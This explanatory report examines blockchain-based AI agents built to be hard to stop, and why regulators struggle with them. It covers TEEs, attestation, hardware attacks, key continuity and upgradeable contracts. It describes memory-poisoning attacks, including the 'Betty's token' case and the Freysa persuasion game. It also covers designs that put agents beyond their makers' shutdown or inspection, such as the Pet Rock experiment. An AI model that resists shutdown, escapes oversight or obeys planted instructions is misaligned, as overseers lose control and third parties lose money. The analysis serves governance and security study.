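# Decentralized AI agents on blockchains and why they resist regulation

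## What is a decentralized AI agent, and how does it differ from ordinary software?

A decentralized AI agent, or DeAgent, is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It controls its own money on a blockchain and runs on infrastructure that resists interference, even by the person who launched it. Cryptocurrency developers began releasing these agents in 2024. The agents post on social media, trade tokens, help run shared funds and, in at least one experiment, launch other agents.

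Decentralized AI agents interest regulators because AI rules are generally addressed to a person or company. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) argues that every major framework, from the European Union's AI Act to AI companies' own safety policies, assumes there is an identifiable developer, deployer or operator who can receive and carry out an order. Decentralized AI, the paper argues, either removes that person or leaves them without any power over the system. How far this is true depends on which machine holds the agent's private key, which machine runs the model, and who pays for both.

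### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a second program, called a harness. The harness supplies standing instructions, a memory and a set of tools, such as a web search, a social media account or a wallet. It sends the model a description of the goal and the current situation. The model writes a plan and names a tool, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build decentralized AI agents (DeAgents), describes the cycle as plan, reason, act and observe.

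The model usually stays the same. The agent appears to learn because the harness stores text and later feeds it back to the model. Outsiders can tamper with this text, which can lead an agent with a wallet to make a bad payment. One developer told Hu and colleagues about an attack on Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue tokens and spawn new agents. Adversaries flooded an agent's Twitter feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own property.

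Most agents run in a commercial cloud. Each turn of the loop calls a model at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The agent's owner pays for the call, and either the owner or the company can end the arrangement. If the agent uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the model company can no longer stop it, but the agent's owner and whoever owns the computer it runs on still can.

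### Blockchains, keys and contracts

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies, without a central operator. According to *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, the network gathers transactions into blocks, links each block cryptographically to the one before, and follows a consensus procedure to agree on the current state. Changing an old entry would break the links after it. Validators propose and check new blocks. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, they lock up a deposit and can lose part of it if they break the rules.

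Money on a blockchain sits at an address, and whoever holds the address's private key, a very large secret number, controls the money. On Ethereum, wallet software multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by this number to get a public key, then derives the address from the public key. This calculation is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. A program with the private key can digitally sign a transaction, and anyone can check the signature without learning the key. The check shows that the signer had the key, but not whether a person, a script or a language model used it.

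A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that every computer maintaining the chain runs identically. It can also hold money under rules in its code. A stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, is typically a smart contract with a list of balances and rules for changing them. A decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO) uses smart contracts to run a common fund. Members vote, often in proportion to the tokens they own, and the contracts can count the votes and release the money. Some DeAgents answer to a DAO for certain decisions, such as software updates.

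### One payment, from decision to settlement

Suppose an agent has to pay 20 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to rent a graphics processor for a day. On Ethereum, the payment works roughly like this.

1. The harness puts the invoice, the agent's balance and its goal into a prompt. The model returns a short piece of structured text that names the payment tool, the amount and the recipient's address. No money has moved yet.
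2. Ordinary code reads the text. If the developer has set limits, such as a daily maximum or a list of approved recipients, the code applies them here.
3. Wallet software builds a transaction that instructs the USDC contract to transfer 20 units. It adds a serial number, so that nobody can submit the same payment twice, and a fee in ether, Ethereum's own currency. It then signs the transaction with the private key.
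4. The agent's computer sends the signed transaction to the network. A validator checks the signature, the serial number and the money for the fee, and includes the transaction in a block.
5. The other validators run the same instruction. The USDC contract subtracts 20 from the agent's balance and adds 20 to the recipient's. If the agent has too little USDC, the transfer fails, though the agent still loses the fee.
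6. Once enough validators have voted for the block, the payment is final. The harness reads the new balance from the chain and passes it to the model as the next observation.

Everything before the fourth step happens on other machines. The validators check whether the transaction is in proper form and can pay its fee, but they cannot tell whether the model misread the invoice. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, points out that such a payment cannot be reversed. A mistake in the first step becomes a permanent transfer by the sixth unless a limit catches it in the second.

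### Where the model runs

An AI agent's model almost never runs on the blockchain itself, because computers on a blockchain check each other by repeating each other's work. A model with 27 billion parameters, small enough for a desktop computer, performs about 54 billion arithmetic operations for each fragment of a word it produces, at the usual estimate of two per parameter. Thousands of machines would have to repeat all of those operations. They would also have to get exactly the same answer, which is difficult because language models commonly pick their words with some randomness. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes two computational worlds that somebody has to bridge: adaptive agents that reason off the chain under uncertainty, and deterministic systems on the chain that execute formal rules.

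The builders say much the same. A manager at a decentralized-finance company told Hu and colleagues that neither the models nor the logic connecting them is on the chain, and that the agents interact on centralized platforms. Another interviewee said, "You cannot run AI agents on blockchain". Even the agent that the study calls "fully on-chain" runs inside sealed hardware on a server, according to its developer; the blockchain holds the money and the rules for moving it.

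That sealed hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A DeAgent can keep its private key in a TEE, and the hardware can issue a remote attestation, a signed statement identifying the program running inside.

The server may come from a decentralized physical infrastructure network (DePIN), a market in which independent owners rent out hardware for tokens. Akash and io.net rent out graphics processors, and Phala Network combines this kind of market with TEEs so that owners can host an agent without seeing inside it. Wu reports that io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, a count inflated by fake sign-ups in 2024, but that only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day.

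A blockchain can keep running when the services around it fail. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud division took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other cryptocurrency platforms within minutes, but Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running, as Wu notes. An agent that held its funds on Ethereum but ran its model on Amazon's servers would still have had its money, but it would have been unable to make decisions during the outage.

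### Comparison with cloud agents and trading bots

Programs have traded cryptocurrency without human approval for years, and some of them hold keys. Gong describes them as rule-bound bots that watch the chain for a price gap or a loan in default and then execute a fixed strategy. A language-model agent can take an open-ended instruction and work out the steps, including ones its developer never listed. A DeAgent also differs in custody. The table shows the usual arrangement for the first two kinds of program and the intended one for a DeAgent.

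| | Ordinary cloud agent | Trading bot with a wallet | DeAgent, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it chooses actions | A language model plans and calls tools | Fixed rules or a set strategy | A language model plans and calls tools |
| Who holds the keys | The owner or a wallet company, if it has a wallet at all | The operator, who keeps a copy on the server | The agent's own program, normally inside a TEE, with no human copy |
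| Who can change the code | The developer or owner | The operator | Nobody alone; in some designs a group of key-holders or a DAO vote |
| Who pays for compute | The owner or user | The operator | The agent, from cryptocurrency it holds |
| Who can end it | The owner, the cloud host or the model company | The operator or the server host | No single party, unless the builder included a way to stop it |

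Real systems often combine features of ordinary software and decentralized agents. Hu and Rong describe a scale of financial independence. At the low end, an agent spends from a corporate budget. Next come custodial wallets, where a company keeps the key on the agent's behalf. Further along, agents hold their own keys, earn their own income and finally pay for their own computing. Even an agent far along this scale may still depend on a developer for its code. Hu and colleagues interviewed mostly developers and founders in the field and found no agreed definition of a decentralized agent.

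On Gong's view, a program's financial danger depends more on its authority over assets than on its intelligence. Gong would count a simple script with authority over a wallet as a financial agent if it can move assets, but would exclude a sophisticated chatbot that cannot create an obligation. A language model still matters to regulators because it makes an agent's behaviour hard to predict from its code, so they learn less from reading that code in advance than from reading an ordinary bot's.

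### Autonomy and sovereignty

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates without continuous human direction, and sovereignty as the degree to which no single outside party can shut it down. A cloud agent that writes software overnight without supervision has a good deal of autonomy but no sovereignty, because its operator can stop it at any time. A smart contract that follows one rigid, unchangeable rule has almost no autonomy and a good deal of sovereignty. Sovereignty does not have its political meaning here, since the agent has no claim to rule anything and no recognised right to exist.

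In Hu and Rong's account, an agent gets its sovereignty from the systems it runs on. They use the term "infrastructural hardness" for the degree to which those systems resist intervention by any one party. They look at how many independent machines run the program, whether the agent alone controls its keys, whether anyone can change the code or settings on their own, and whether the agent can survive losing a supplier. The same agent can therefore be much harder to stop on one network than on another.

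The paper places three systems on the scale. Spore.fun ranks near the top because its agents keep their keys in TEEs on Phala's network and, according to the paper, even the original developers cannot terminate an agent or take its keys. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, ranks lower because it relied on a Twitter account that the company could suspend. Freysa, a game in which people tried to talk an agent into releasing a prize fund, was sovereign only over that decision.

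Spore.fun's placement needs a qualification, because a developer who worked on it told Hu and colleagues that his team had added a kill switch. If the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the server stops running that agent. The rule is automatic, and perhaps no developer can invoke it at will, but people chose it.

Hu and Rong's two 2026 papers are also in tension. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* holds that no layer has to be fully decentralized, because partial decentralization across several layers is enough to keep any single point of intervention from governing the system. *Sovereign Agents* says that an agent remains vulnerable to failures at any layer. The second claim fits an agent that needs all its parts at once. If it cannot act without one company's model, that company can stop it, however safe its keys are. The first becomes plausible when the agent can replace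 a lost part, for instance by moving from a commercial cloud to a DePIN. To judge how hard an agent is to stop, it is therefore more useful to check whether each part has a substitute, and whether the agent can switch to it without human help, than to count the decentralized layers.

### Origins

Hu and colleagues trace decentralized AI agents to the debut on 17 June 2024 of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey conceived as a performance experiment. It posted absurd and provocative messages on Twitter, drew a large following and acquired cryptocurrency, some of it from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its independence was limited, and Ayrey later considered setting up a charitable trust to hold its assets, with a board of trustees to guide it, which would have put named people back in charge.

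ElizaOS, an open-source framework, then gave other developers a ready-made harness that connected to wallets and social media. Virtuals Protocol, a company toolkit, let people build agents with little programming. Flashbots, a blockchain research group, ran what Hu and colleagues call the first complete version of the framework inside a TEE, under the name "Set The Pet Rock Free". Spore.fun combined ElizaOS with Phala's network.

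Speculation grew faster than the technology. Hu and colleagues cite a total market value of $10 billion for DeAgents in December 2024. The closest recent figure, from CoinGecko's *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap*, was $2.79 billion in early July 2026, but the two counts may cover different tokens, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Neither figure measures what agents own. The two largest entries on the CoinGecko list belonged to Venice, a private AI service, and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a merger of several blockchain projects. Buyers of either token were investing in an AI business or network.

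Larger companies have taken a more cautious approach to building payment systems for agents. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase documents x402, a method that lets a program pay for a web service in stablecoins as it makes the request. Wu wrote in May 2026 that most deployments of transacting agents include spending limits and a list of approved actions. Gong recommends this pattern as "bounded autonomy," in which the agent acts under a mandate and a person or institution remains legally responsible. These agents use the same keys, contracts and stablecoins as a DeAgent, but their owners can still switch them off.

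### The claim that regulation fails

*Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?* (Hu, Rong and Tay, 2025) first made the general argument that agents no one can control escape the law. In an abstract of the paper, Hu (2025) likens the resilience of such systems to a virus spreading through a biological network and calls them "ungovernable" in the conventional sense. In a later paper, Hu and Rong reduce the problem to two gaps. There is an accountability gap when no responsible person can be found, and an incapacitation gap when the person is known but cannot change or stop the system. They add that decentralized AI is not absolutely ungovernable, and that rules built into the underlying technology might succeed where orders to people fail.

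The 2025 argument has four parts, which its authors call invalidities. Hu and colleagues restate them in *Trustless Autonomy*, and each can be tested separately:

- Territorial: the agent operates on a network without borders, so no single country's law fully applies to it.
- Technical: the agent's design resists control from outside.
- Enforcement: regulators may find and punish the people who launched the agent and still be unable to stop it.
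- Accountability: the agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, charge it with a crime or hold it liable.

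## What does sealed hardware hide from its host and from overseers?

The claim that an agent's design resists outside control depends mostly on the trusted execution environment (TEE). The agent has to store its private key on a computer that usually belongs to somebody else. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, explains that keeping a key on a phone or laptop is fairly simple, but large language models need more computing power than such devices have. The agent therefore runs on a remote server, whose operator may be hostile.

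*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as a way of separating three roles. A cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. In a DeAgent, the program controls the data instead of a customer.

### Isolation, measurement and attestation

The administrator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the program's memory and stops the machine's other software from altering it. Even the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, is locked out. Intel's older system, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so an agent's existing software can run inside with few changes. The protection covers only the memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD system, treats the network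 and the disks as untrusted, so the program has to encrypt whatever it sends or saves.

The host could still load a different program from the one users expect. To reveal a substitution, the processor computes a hash of the software as it loads, called its measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same file but changes completely if one character of the file changes. If the developer has published the source code and a way to rebuild the program exactly, anyone can compute the expected measurement and compare it with the processor's.

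Remote attestation makes this comparison possible from a distance. The TEE produces a signed document called a quote. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the builders' account of an early agent in a TEE, gives the main contents of a quote from Intel TDX:

- the measurement of the virtual machine and its settings;
- a space that the program fills in itself, for example with a public key;
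- the state of the hardware, including whether its firmware is up to date;
- a chain of signatures that leads back to Intel's public key.

Intel certifies a key in each machine, that key certifies another, and the last key in the chain signs the quote, so a user who relies on the quote relies on Intel. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists what a user of AMD's system has to trust: AMD, its firmware, some standard cryptographic methods, and whoever has physical possession of the server.

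To create a wallet, the agent's program generates a private key inside the TEE, calculates the matching public key and includes it in the quote. This links a blockchain address to a particular program. No human sees the private key, as long as the program doesn't export it and the hardware works as promised. An outsider can check the program by reading its source code, but has to trust the hardware.

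Another way to protect an agent's key, described in the forum proposal, is to split it into shares held by several servers, each running a copy of the agent. When the servers agree on a transaction, they sign it together without assembling the whole key, and the money stays safe as long as most of the servers are secure. A third method attaches a mathematical proof that the approved program produced the transaction, but generating such proofs for advanced models is still very demanding. Nous Research maintains that only a TEE can give a program exclusive ownership of a secret. This is true in a narrow sense, since the people running the servers could pool their shares and rebuild the key, but a user who only wants to keep thieves out may not need exclusive ownership.

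### Moving to another machine, and who approves updates

A TEE normally encrypts a program's saved data with a key derived from a secret in that one chip. If the machine breaks, no other machine can read the data. An agent that had stored its wallet key this way would lose access to its money. *Dstack* (2025), a paper on a framework for running software in TEEs, replaces the chip's key with a key management service under the control of a blockchain. In outline, such a service works like this:

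1. A new machine starts the agent's program in its own TEE and produces a quote.
2. The service checks the quote's signatures and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs, which a smart contract can store.
3. If the measurement is on the list, the service sends the agent's keys over an encrypted connection.
4. The agent decrypts a backup of its memory and carries on with the same wallet.

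Researchers call this key continuity. It lets an agent survive the loss of a host. The dstack framework also supports hardware from different manufacturers and running several copies of one application. But key continuity also means that anyone who breaks into a single approved machine may be able to copy the key.

Key continuity also gives great power to whoever can edit the list of approved programs. A developer with this power could approve a new version of an agent that is identical to the old one except for a line that sends the whole balance to the developer. The service would find the new measurement on the list and release the key, and the new version would empty the wallet. The developer could do this without ever seeing the private key and while the TEE worked as designed.

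One developer told Hu and colleagues that his company offers three ways to authorise updates: a single key, a multisig (which requires several key-holders to sign), or the rules of a DAO. With a single key, the developer controls the agent much as an ordinary software company controls its product. A multisig prevents one person from acting alone, but a court may still be able to identify the key-holders and give them orders. Another interviewee, who had created a blockchain social app, saw such a group as a safeguard because it could co-sign an upgrade or freeze an agent.

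A builder can also rule out updates altogether. This stops anyone from slipping in a malicious version, but it also prevents repairs, because even a security patch changes the measurement. An outsider judging an agent's independence should check its update rules as well as its quote, because the quote describes only the program now running, which somebody may have the right to replace.

### The Pet Rock experiment

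TEE_HEE, from the 2024 Pet Rock experiment, is the best-documented early attempt to put an agent beyond its makers' reach. Its builders came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a Flashbots project. The project's code repository dates to 29 October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

With agents like Truth Terminal, the public could not check whether the operators posted the model's words faithfully. A creator who has the account's password can write or delete posts in the agent's name, and no one can verify a promise to forget the password. The builders hoped to solve this problem by using a TEE to show that no human could interfere.

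The wallet was the easy part, since the program could generate a private key in the enclave and never release it. The Twitter account was harder, because Twitter offers several ways to recover a lost account and a developer could use any of them to get back in. The builders wrote a program that closed these routes one by one:

1. The program opened a web browser inside the TEE, and the builders gave it the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that there was none and changed the password to one it had generated itself.
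2. It logged in to Twitter and changed that password too. It linked the Twitter account to the email address it now controlled, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other session.
3. It obtained an access token, which let it read and post through Twitter's interface for software. After that, the agent posted every 30 minutes.

The program produced its quote immediately after resetting the password and included the name of the Twitter account. If the hardware was sound and the published code did what the builders said, a quote with that name could exist only after the program had taken over the account. The quote is good evidence that the program controlled the account at that moment, and it also identifies which program was running. This evidence depends on outsiders being able to inspect and rebuild the software. The builders published the source code and a link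 to the measurement, but their post still has "TODO" in place of the links to the quote, the application image and the virtual machine image.

The agent had sole control of the Twitter account for only seven days after launch. The program then printed the credentials to a log so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The builders describe this as a safety feature. They mention releasing only the Twitter credentials, so the Ethereum key may have stayed sealed.

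Even during that week, the agent depended on outside companies. Twitter could suspend its account, and Cock.li ran the email service that could reset the account's password. The language model ran outside the enclave. TEE_HEE sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models, and the builders acknowledge trusting it to run the model faithfully. If OpenRouter had substituted a different model or a human writer, the quote would have looked the same. The agent also ran on a single machine, and the builders note that they could unplug it.

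Hu and colleagues describe TEE_HEE as a complete version of ElizaOS in a TEE and say that it demonstrated economic self-sustainability. The builders' post supports neither claim. It does not mention ElizaOS, and although the agent could send and receive ether, the post does not describe it earning income or paying for its own computing. The experiment showed that a program can take exclusive control of an ordinary online account for a limited time, but not that an agent can operate independently.

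### What a TEE promises

A TEE is designed to stop the host from reading the program's memory (secrecy) and from changing the program or its data while it runs (integrity).

A TEE does not guarantee that the program inside it will keep running. The virtual machine that held TEE_HEE had no remote login, and an administrator could not inspect or influence it but could still stop it. The host also controls the network connection, so it can delay or block the agent's messages even if it cannot read them.

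*AMD SEV-SNP* notes that attestation proves which code was loaded into a TEE, but not that the code is correct. If a bug makes an agent pay every invoice twice, the TEE will protect that code from tampering just as it would protect correct code. A TEE also can't correct a language model's bad answers or detect false information that arrives over the network. It can keep a host from altering a price after the agent has received it, but it can't check whether the price was right.

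### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could break both promises. Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory. A third, TEE.fail, worked on the DDR5 memory in newer servers. All three place a small device called an interposer between the processor and its memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built theirs for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

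The attacks exploit a shortcut in the way server chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that when a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same, as long as the encryption key has not changed. An observer can work out secrets from the repeated patterns. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, and a software update cannot restore it.

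TEE.fail had different consequences for each manufacturer:

- **Intel:** The researchers extracted a key that certifies quotes, from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They could then forge quotes for programs that were not running in a TEE at all.
- **AMD:** They recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine, even though AMD's newest defence against this type of attack was switched on.
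- **Nvidia:** They combined forged Intel quotes with an Nvidia attestation from another computer, and passed off unprotected AI workloads as protected ones.

They also defeated the Intel protection for every application that relied on dstack, the framework that TEE_HEE had used a year earlier. On Secret Network, a blockchain for private smart contracts, they extracted one computer's key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. Breaking into one machine therefore exposed the whole network's secrets, which is the risk of key continuity.

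A DeAgent could lose all its money in an attack of this kind. The machine's owner could copy the private key and sign a transfer, which the blockchain would accept as the agent's own. A person with a forged quote could also secretly control an agent that users believed was sealed. In principle, police who reached a running machine could use the same methods to read the agent's key.

The attacks are hard to carry out remotely because the attacker has to install the device on the machine and, for TEE.fail, also control its operating system. When the researchers announced TEE.fail in October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

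The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for not planning a fix. Nvidia learned of the problem in June 2025 and acknowledged it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a flaw in its security processor even though an attacker would need physical access to exploit it.

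Schneier rejects the manufacturers' defence and argues that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. *AMD SEV-SNP* agrees with the manufacturers and says that the attacks confirm their decision to exclude physical threats. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, because the bank has a contract with the host and the host guards its buildings. But a DePIN may accept a machine from anywhere in the world if it presents a valid quote. The machine's owner has physical access, and also has a motive to attack if an agent on it holds a large balance. In this case, the exclusion removes much of the protection that a DeAgent needs against an unknown host.

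Some networks have responded by checking where machines are. Secret Labs, the company behind Secret Network, joined Phala and several other projects to launch Proof of Cloud, in which operators verify that each other's servers are in data centres that prevent physical access. Flashbots also relies on known hosts. In October 2025 it assessed a separate attack that measures how long operations take on Intel TDX. Its *T-time attack analysis* concluded that Flashbots products were safe because the company trusted its cloud providers not to tamper with the hypervisor, although a TEE is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

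Moving an agent to a guarded data centre makes its key harder to steal but gives the agent a host that a government can identify. This complicates the idea of infrastructural hardness, because an anonymous host that is hard for regulators to find may also be the one best placed to steal from the agent.

Guarding a building does not stop every attack, because some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released or planned fixes for a fault that an administrator could exploit on some newer chips. The host still has to install the update, so a key management service has to check each machine's version before it releases a key.

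### What overseers can and cannot see

A DeAgent's finances can be unusually visible while its decisions are unusually well hidden. The table shows where an outsider, such as a regulator or an investor, could look for information about an agent whose model runs inside a TEE.

| Question | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|
| What did the agent pay, and to which address? | The public ledger, if the agent's own address is known |
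| Which program controls the address? | The quote, if it includes the public key |
| Who can replace the program? | The update rules, if they are in a smart contract or the developer publishes them |
| What are the agent's standing instructions? | The published code, if it contains them |
| What has the agent read and remembered? | Hidden, unless the program publishes it |
| Why did it make a payment? | Hidden; published prompts and replies would give partial evidence |

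The creator of the blockchain social app told Hu and colleagues that visible votes and payments are the big attraction, because everyone can check whether the agent is following a proposal. This works well for an agent that distributes grants under a fixed rule. If members voted to pay ten people equally, the ledger shows whether the agent did so. A trading agent is harder to judge, because its purchase of a token looks the same on the ledger whether the model analysed the market well, misread a price or followed an instruction planted by an attacker.

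An auditor would need the agent's prompts, memory and outputs to tell these cases apart. Hu and Rong argue that the features that prevent tampering also prevent this inspection. They write that the machine's owner cannot even tell what program it is running, and so can hardly be held accountable for what the program does.

An agent can be tamper-proof without keeping everything secret, so their argument goes too far. The Pet Rock builders say that an agent's passwords and keys must be both secret and protected from tampering, but that its memory, its model and the code connecting them can be public as long as nobody can alter them. A developer could write a program that publishes every prompt and reply, and attestation would let outsiders confirm that this program was running. DeepGov, which uses language models to help allocate public funds, is already open in a similar way. Its co-founder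 David Dao said that anyone can rerun its predictions and trace each edit to its instructions.

Deployers have reasons to keep prompts private. Competitors could copy a trading agent's strategy, and attackers could study its prompts for weaknesses. A published memory might also contain users' private messages. Even a complete record would not fully explain a decision, because the reasons a language model writes down do not always match the process that produced its answer. But the record would still show an auditor what the agent had read before it acted, which is often enough to detect a planted instruction.

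An enclave also hides less when the model runs outside it. TEE_HEE's host could not read its prompts, but OpenRouter received them. A regulator with authority over such a company might be able to demand its records without breaking into the enclave. To keep its prompts from outside companies, an agent has to run its model in a TEE as well, on a processor that supports one, such as one of Nvidia's. Anyone with a legal duty to oversee that kind of agent would need the developer to build in access before launch.

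### Freysa and false memories

Freysa, the 2024 prize-fund game, shows why sealing an agent does not make it reliable. According to Hu and Rong, the agent's decision was binding, and people could override it only by persuading it. The game invited players to send the agent messages, and one player eventually persuaded it that way, without stealing a key or changing any code. A TEE would have protected the program from the host, but it would not have stopped the program from giving the money away, and an attestation quote would still have correctly shown that the approved software was running.

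Freysa is weak evidence about how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the game rewarded people for attacking the agent and let them keep trying. But any agent that controls money and reads messages from strangers gives attackers a similar reward.

Hu and colleagues cite research that found attackers can change what cryptocurrency agents do later by planting false memories in them, for instance through social media. The "Betty's token" attack on Spore.fun worked the same way. Hu and colleagues compare centralized and decentralized agents and rate neither kind as resistant to these attacks.

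False memories are harder to correct in a sealed agent. The owner of an ordinary cloud agent who notices one can delete it and restart the program. If the builder of a DeAgent left no way to edit its memory, the false entry stays in the enclave and nobody outside can correct it. Hu and colleagues call this a governance dilemma: developers use a TEE so that users do not have to trust a human operator, but users then have to trust a model that makes mistakes, with no operator to step in.

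A spending limit can reduce the damage. If the agent's money sits in a smart contract that releases no more than $100 a day, a deceived model can lose only that much each day. The contract applies the limit regardless of the model's output, as long as neither the agent nor an attacker can change the contract's rules.

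## Can smart-contract logic be changed once it is deployed?

A spending limit in a smart contract protects an agent's money only while nobody can rewrite the contract. Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* that no single party, including the original deployer, can modify or end a contract unless its design gives them that power, which many builders do include. On several blockchains, validators or an emergency committee have also moved or frozen money without the holder's consent.

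### Why deployed code stays fixed

To deploy a contract on Ethereum, a developer sends the network a transaction that contains the compiled program. The network calculates an address for the program, usually from the developer's address and the transaction's serial number, and every validator stores it there. Ethereum has no instruction for overwriting a deployed program. If the developer deploys a corrected version, it gets a different address, and the old version stays at the original address, along with any money it holds.

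A public blockchain has no administrator account that can replace a contract's code in everyone's copies, as an administrator could replace a file on an ordinary server. If one validator edits its own copy so that a contract pays out double and then proposes a block with that payout, the other validators run the original code, get different balances and reject the block.

Ethereum once let a contract delete itself if its code included an instruction to do so. Since March 2024, that instruction deletes a contract's code only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract.

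A contract's data can still change. A stablecoin contract, for example, updates its list of balances with every transfer while its code stays the same. Builders who want to change a contract's behaviour later use this difference.

### Ways to build in change

*Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) found that the most popular method is the proxy. A proxy is a small contract that holds the money and the records but takes its rules from a second contract, called the logic contract. An agent's treasury could use one like this:

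1. The agent asks the proxy to make a payment.
2. The proxy looks up the address of the logic contract, which it keeps in its own data.
3. The proxy runs the logic contract's code on its own balance and records.
4. To change the rules, an authorised person deploys a new logic contract and writes its address into the proxy.

After the fourth step, the proxy's code is unchanged and the agent still uses the same address, but the next payment follows the new rules. Anyone who can change the contract address stored in the proxy therefore has as much power over the treasury as someone who could rewrite its code.

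Builders can also grant narrower powers. A contract with an administrator key stores an address and runs certain functions only when that address calls them. A pause function is a stored switch that the contract checks before each payment. A timelock delays a change after it is announced, so that users who dislike it can withdraw their money first. A DAO can hold any of these powers, in which case the contract acts only after token-holders have voted. A developer can permanently give up an administrator key by replacing the stored address with one that nobody controls.

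Some administrators can take money as well as block it. On 1 December 2026, an administrator of USD1, a dollar stablecoin, moved about $27.82 million out of a frozen address linked to a theft from the exchange Binance. Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* reports that the transfer did not need the holder's cooperation. An administrator could do the same to an agent that kept USD1 in an immutable treasury, because the agent's balance is recorded in the stablecoin's contract.

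### How many contracts are upgradeable

*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) classified 44 million contracts and found that 3% were upgradeable proxies. Other studies report higher figures because they count a broader category. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.2% of about 50 million Ethereum contracts were proxies of any kind. Nearly a third of those were a type that developers use to make cheap copies of a contract, and the standard form of this type always points to the same logic. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) looked only at contracts with public source code and found that 6.4% of the 692,369 on Ethereum were proxies.

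The 3% figure is the best estimate of the share of contracts that can change, but it counts an abandoned test contract the same as a large fund. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people use proxies more actively than other contracts. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* excluded contracts that other contracts had mass-produced, and still found 43,650 upgradeable proxies holding more than 736,000 ether in 2023. None of these studies examines the treasuries of AI agents separately, and those may differ from the average.

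Administrators rarely use their power to upgrade contracts. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, another large blockchain, and found that only about 10% had ever changed. But many contracts share the same logic, so one person's change can alter the rules for many users at once. On Ethereum, 65,196 upgraded contracts had only 7,123 distinct upgrade histories.

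An outsider may struggle to tell whether a particular contract can change. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* found 196 different storage locations where contracts keep the address of their logic. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) rechecked contracts that an automated method had flagged as upgradeable proxies and rejected about 70% of them as false positives. To get a reliable answer, a regulator would have to read the code and then find out who holds the keys it mentions.

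### One treasury under three contracts

Suppose an agent's treasury holds 200 ether, and the contract lets the agent withdraw at most one ether a day. A court decides that the money came from a fraud and orders the payments to stop. Whether the payments stop depends on which kind of contract the builder chose.

| Contract | Who could obey the order | How fast | What the agent could spend first |
|---|---|---|---|
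| Immutable, with no administrator | Nobody, through the contract | Never | All 200 ether, over 200 days |
| Pause function held by five people, any three of whom can use it | Any three of the five | Within hours, if the court can reach three willing signers | About 1 ether |
| Pause by token vote | The token-holders together, if enough of them vote in favour | About seven weeks, on the timetable of one large DAO | About 49 ether |

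If the contract is immutable, a court might identify the deployer and find that the deployer can do nothing about it. Hu and Rong call this the incapacitation gap. Governments faced a version of this problem with Tornado Cash, a privacy service built on smart contracts. The court could still give orders to people who receive the agent's payments or, if the treasury held a stablecoin, to the stablecoin's issuer.

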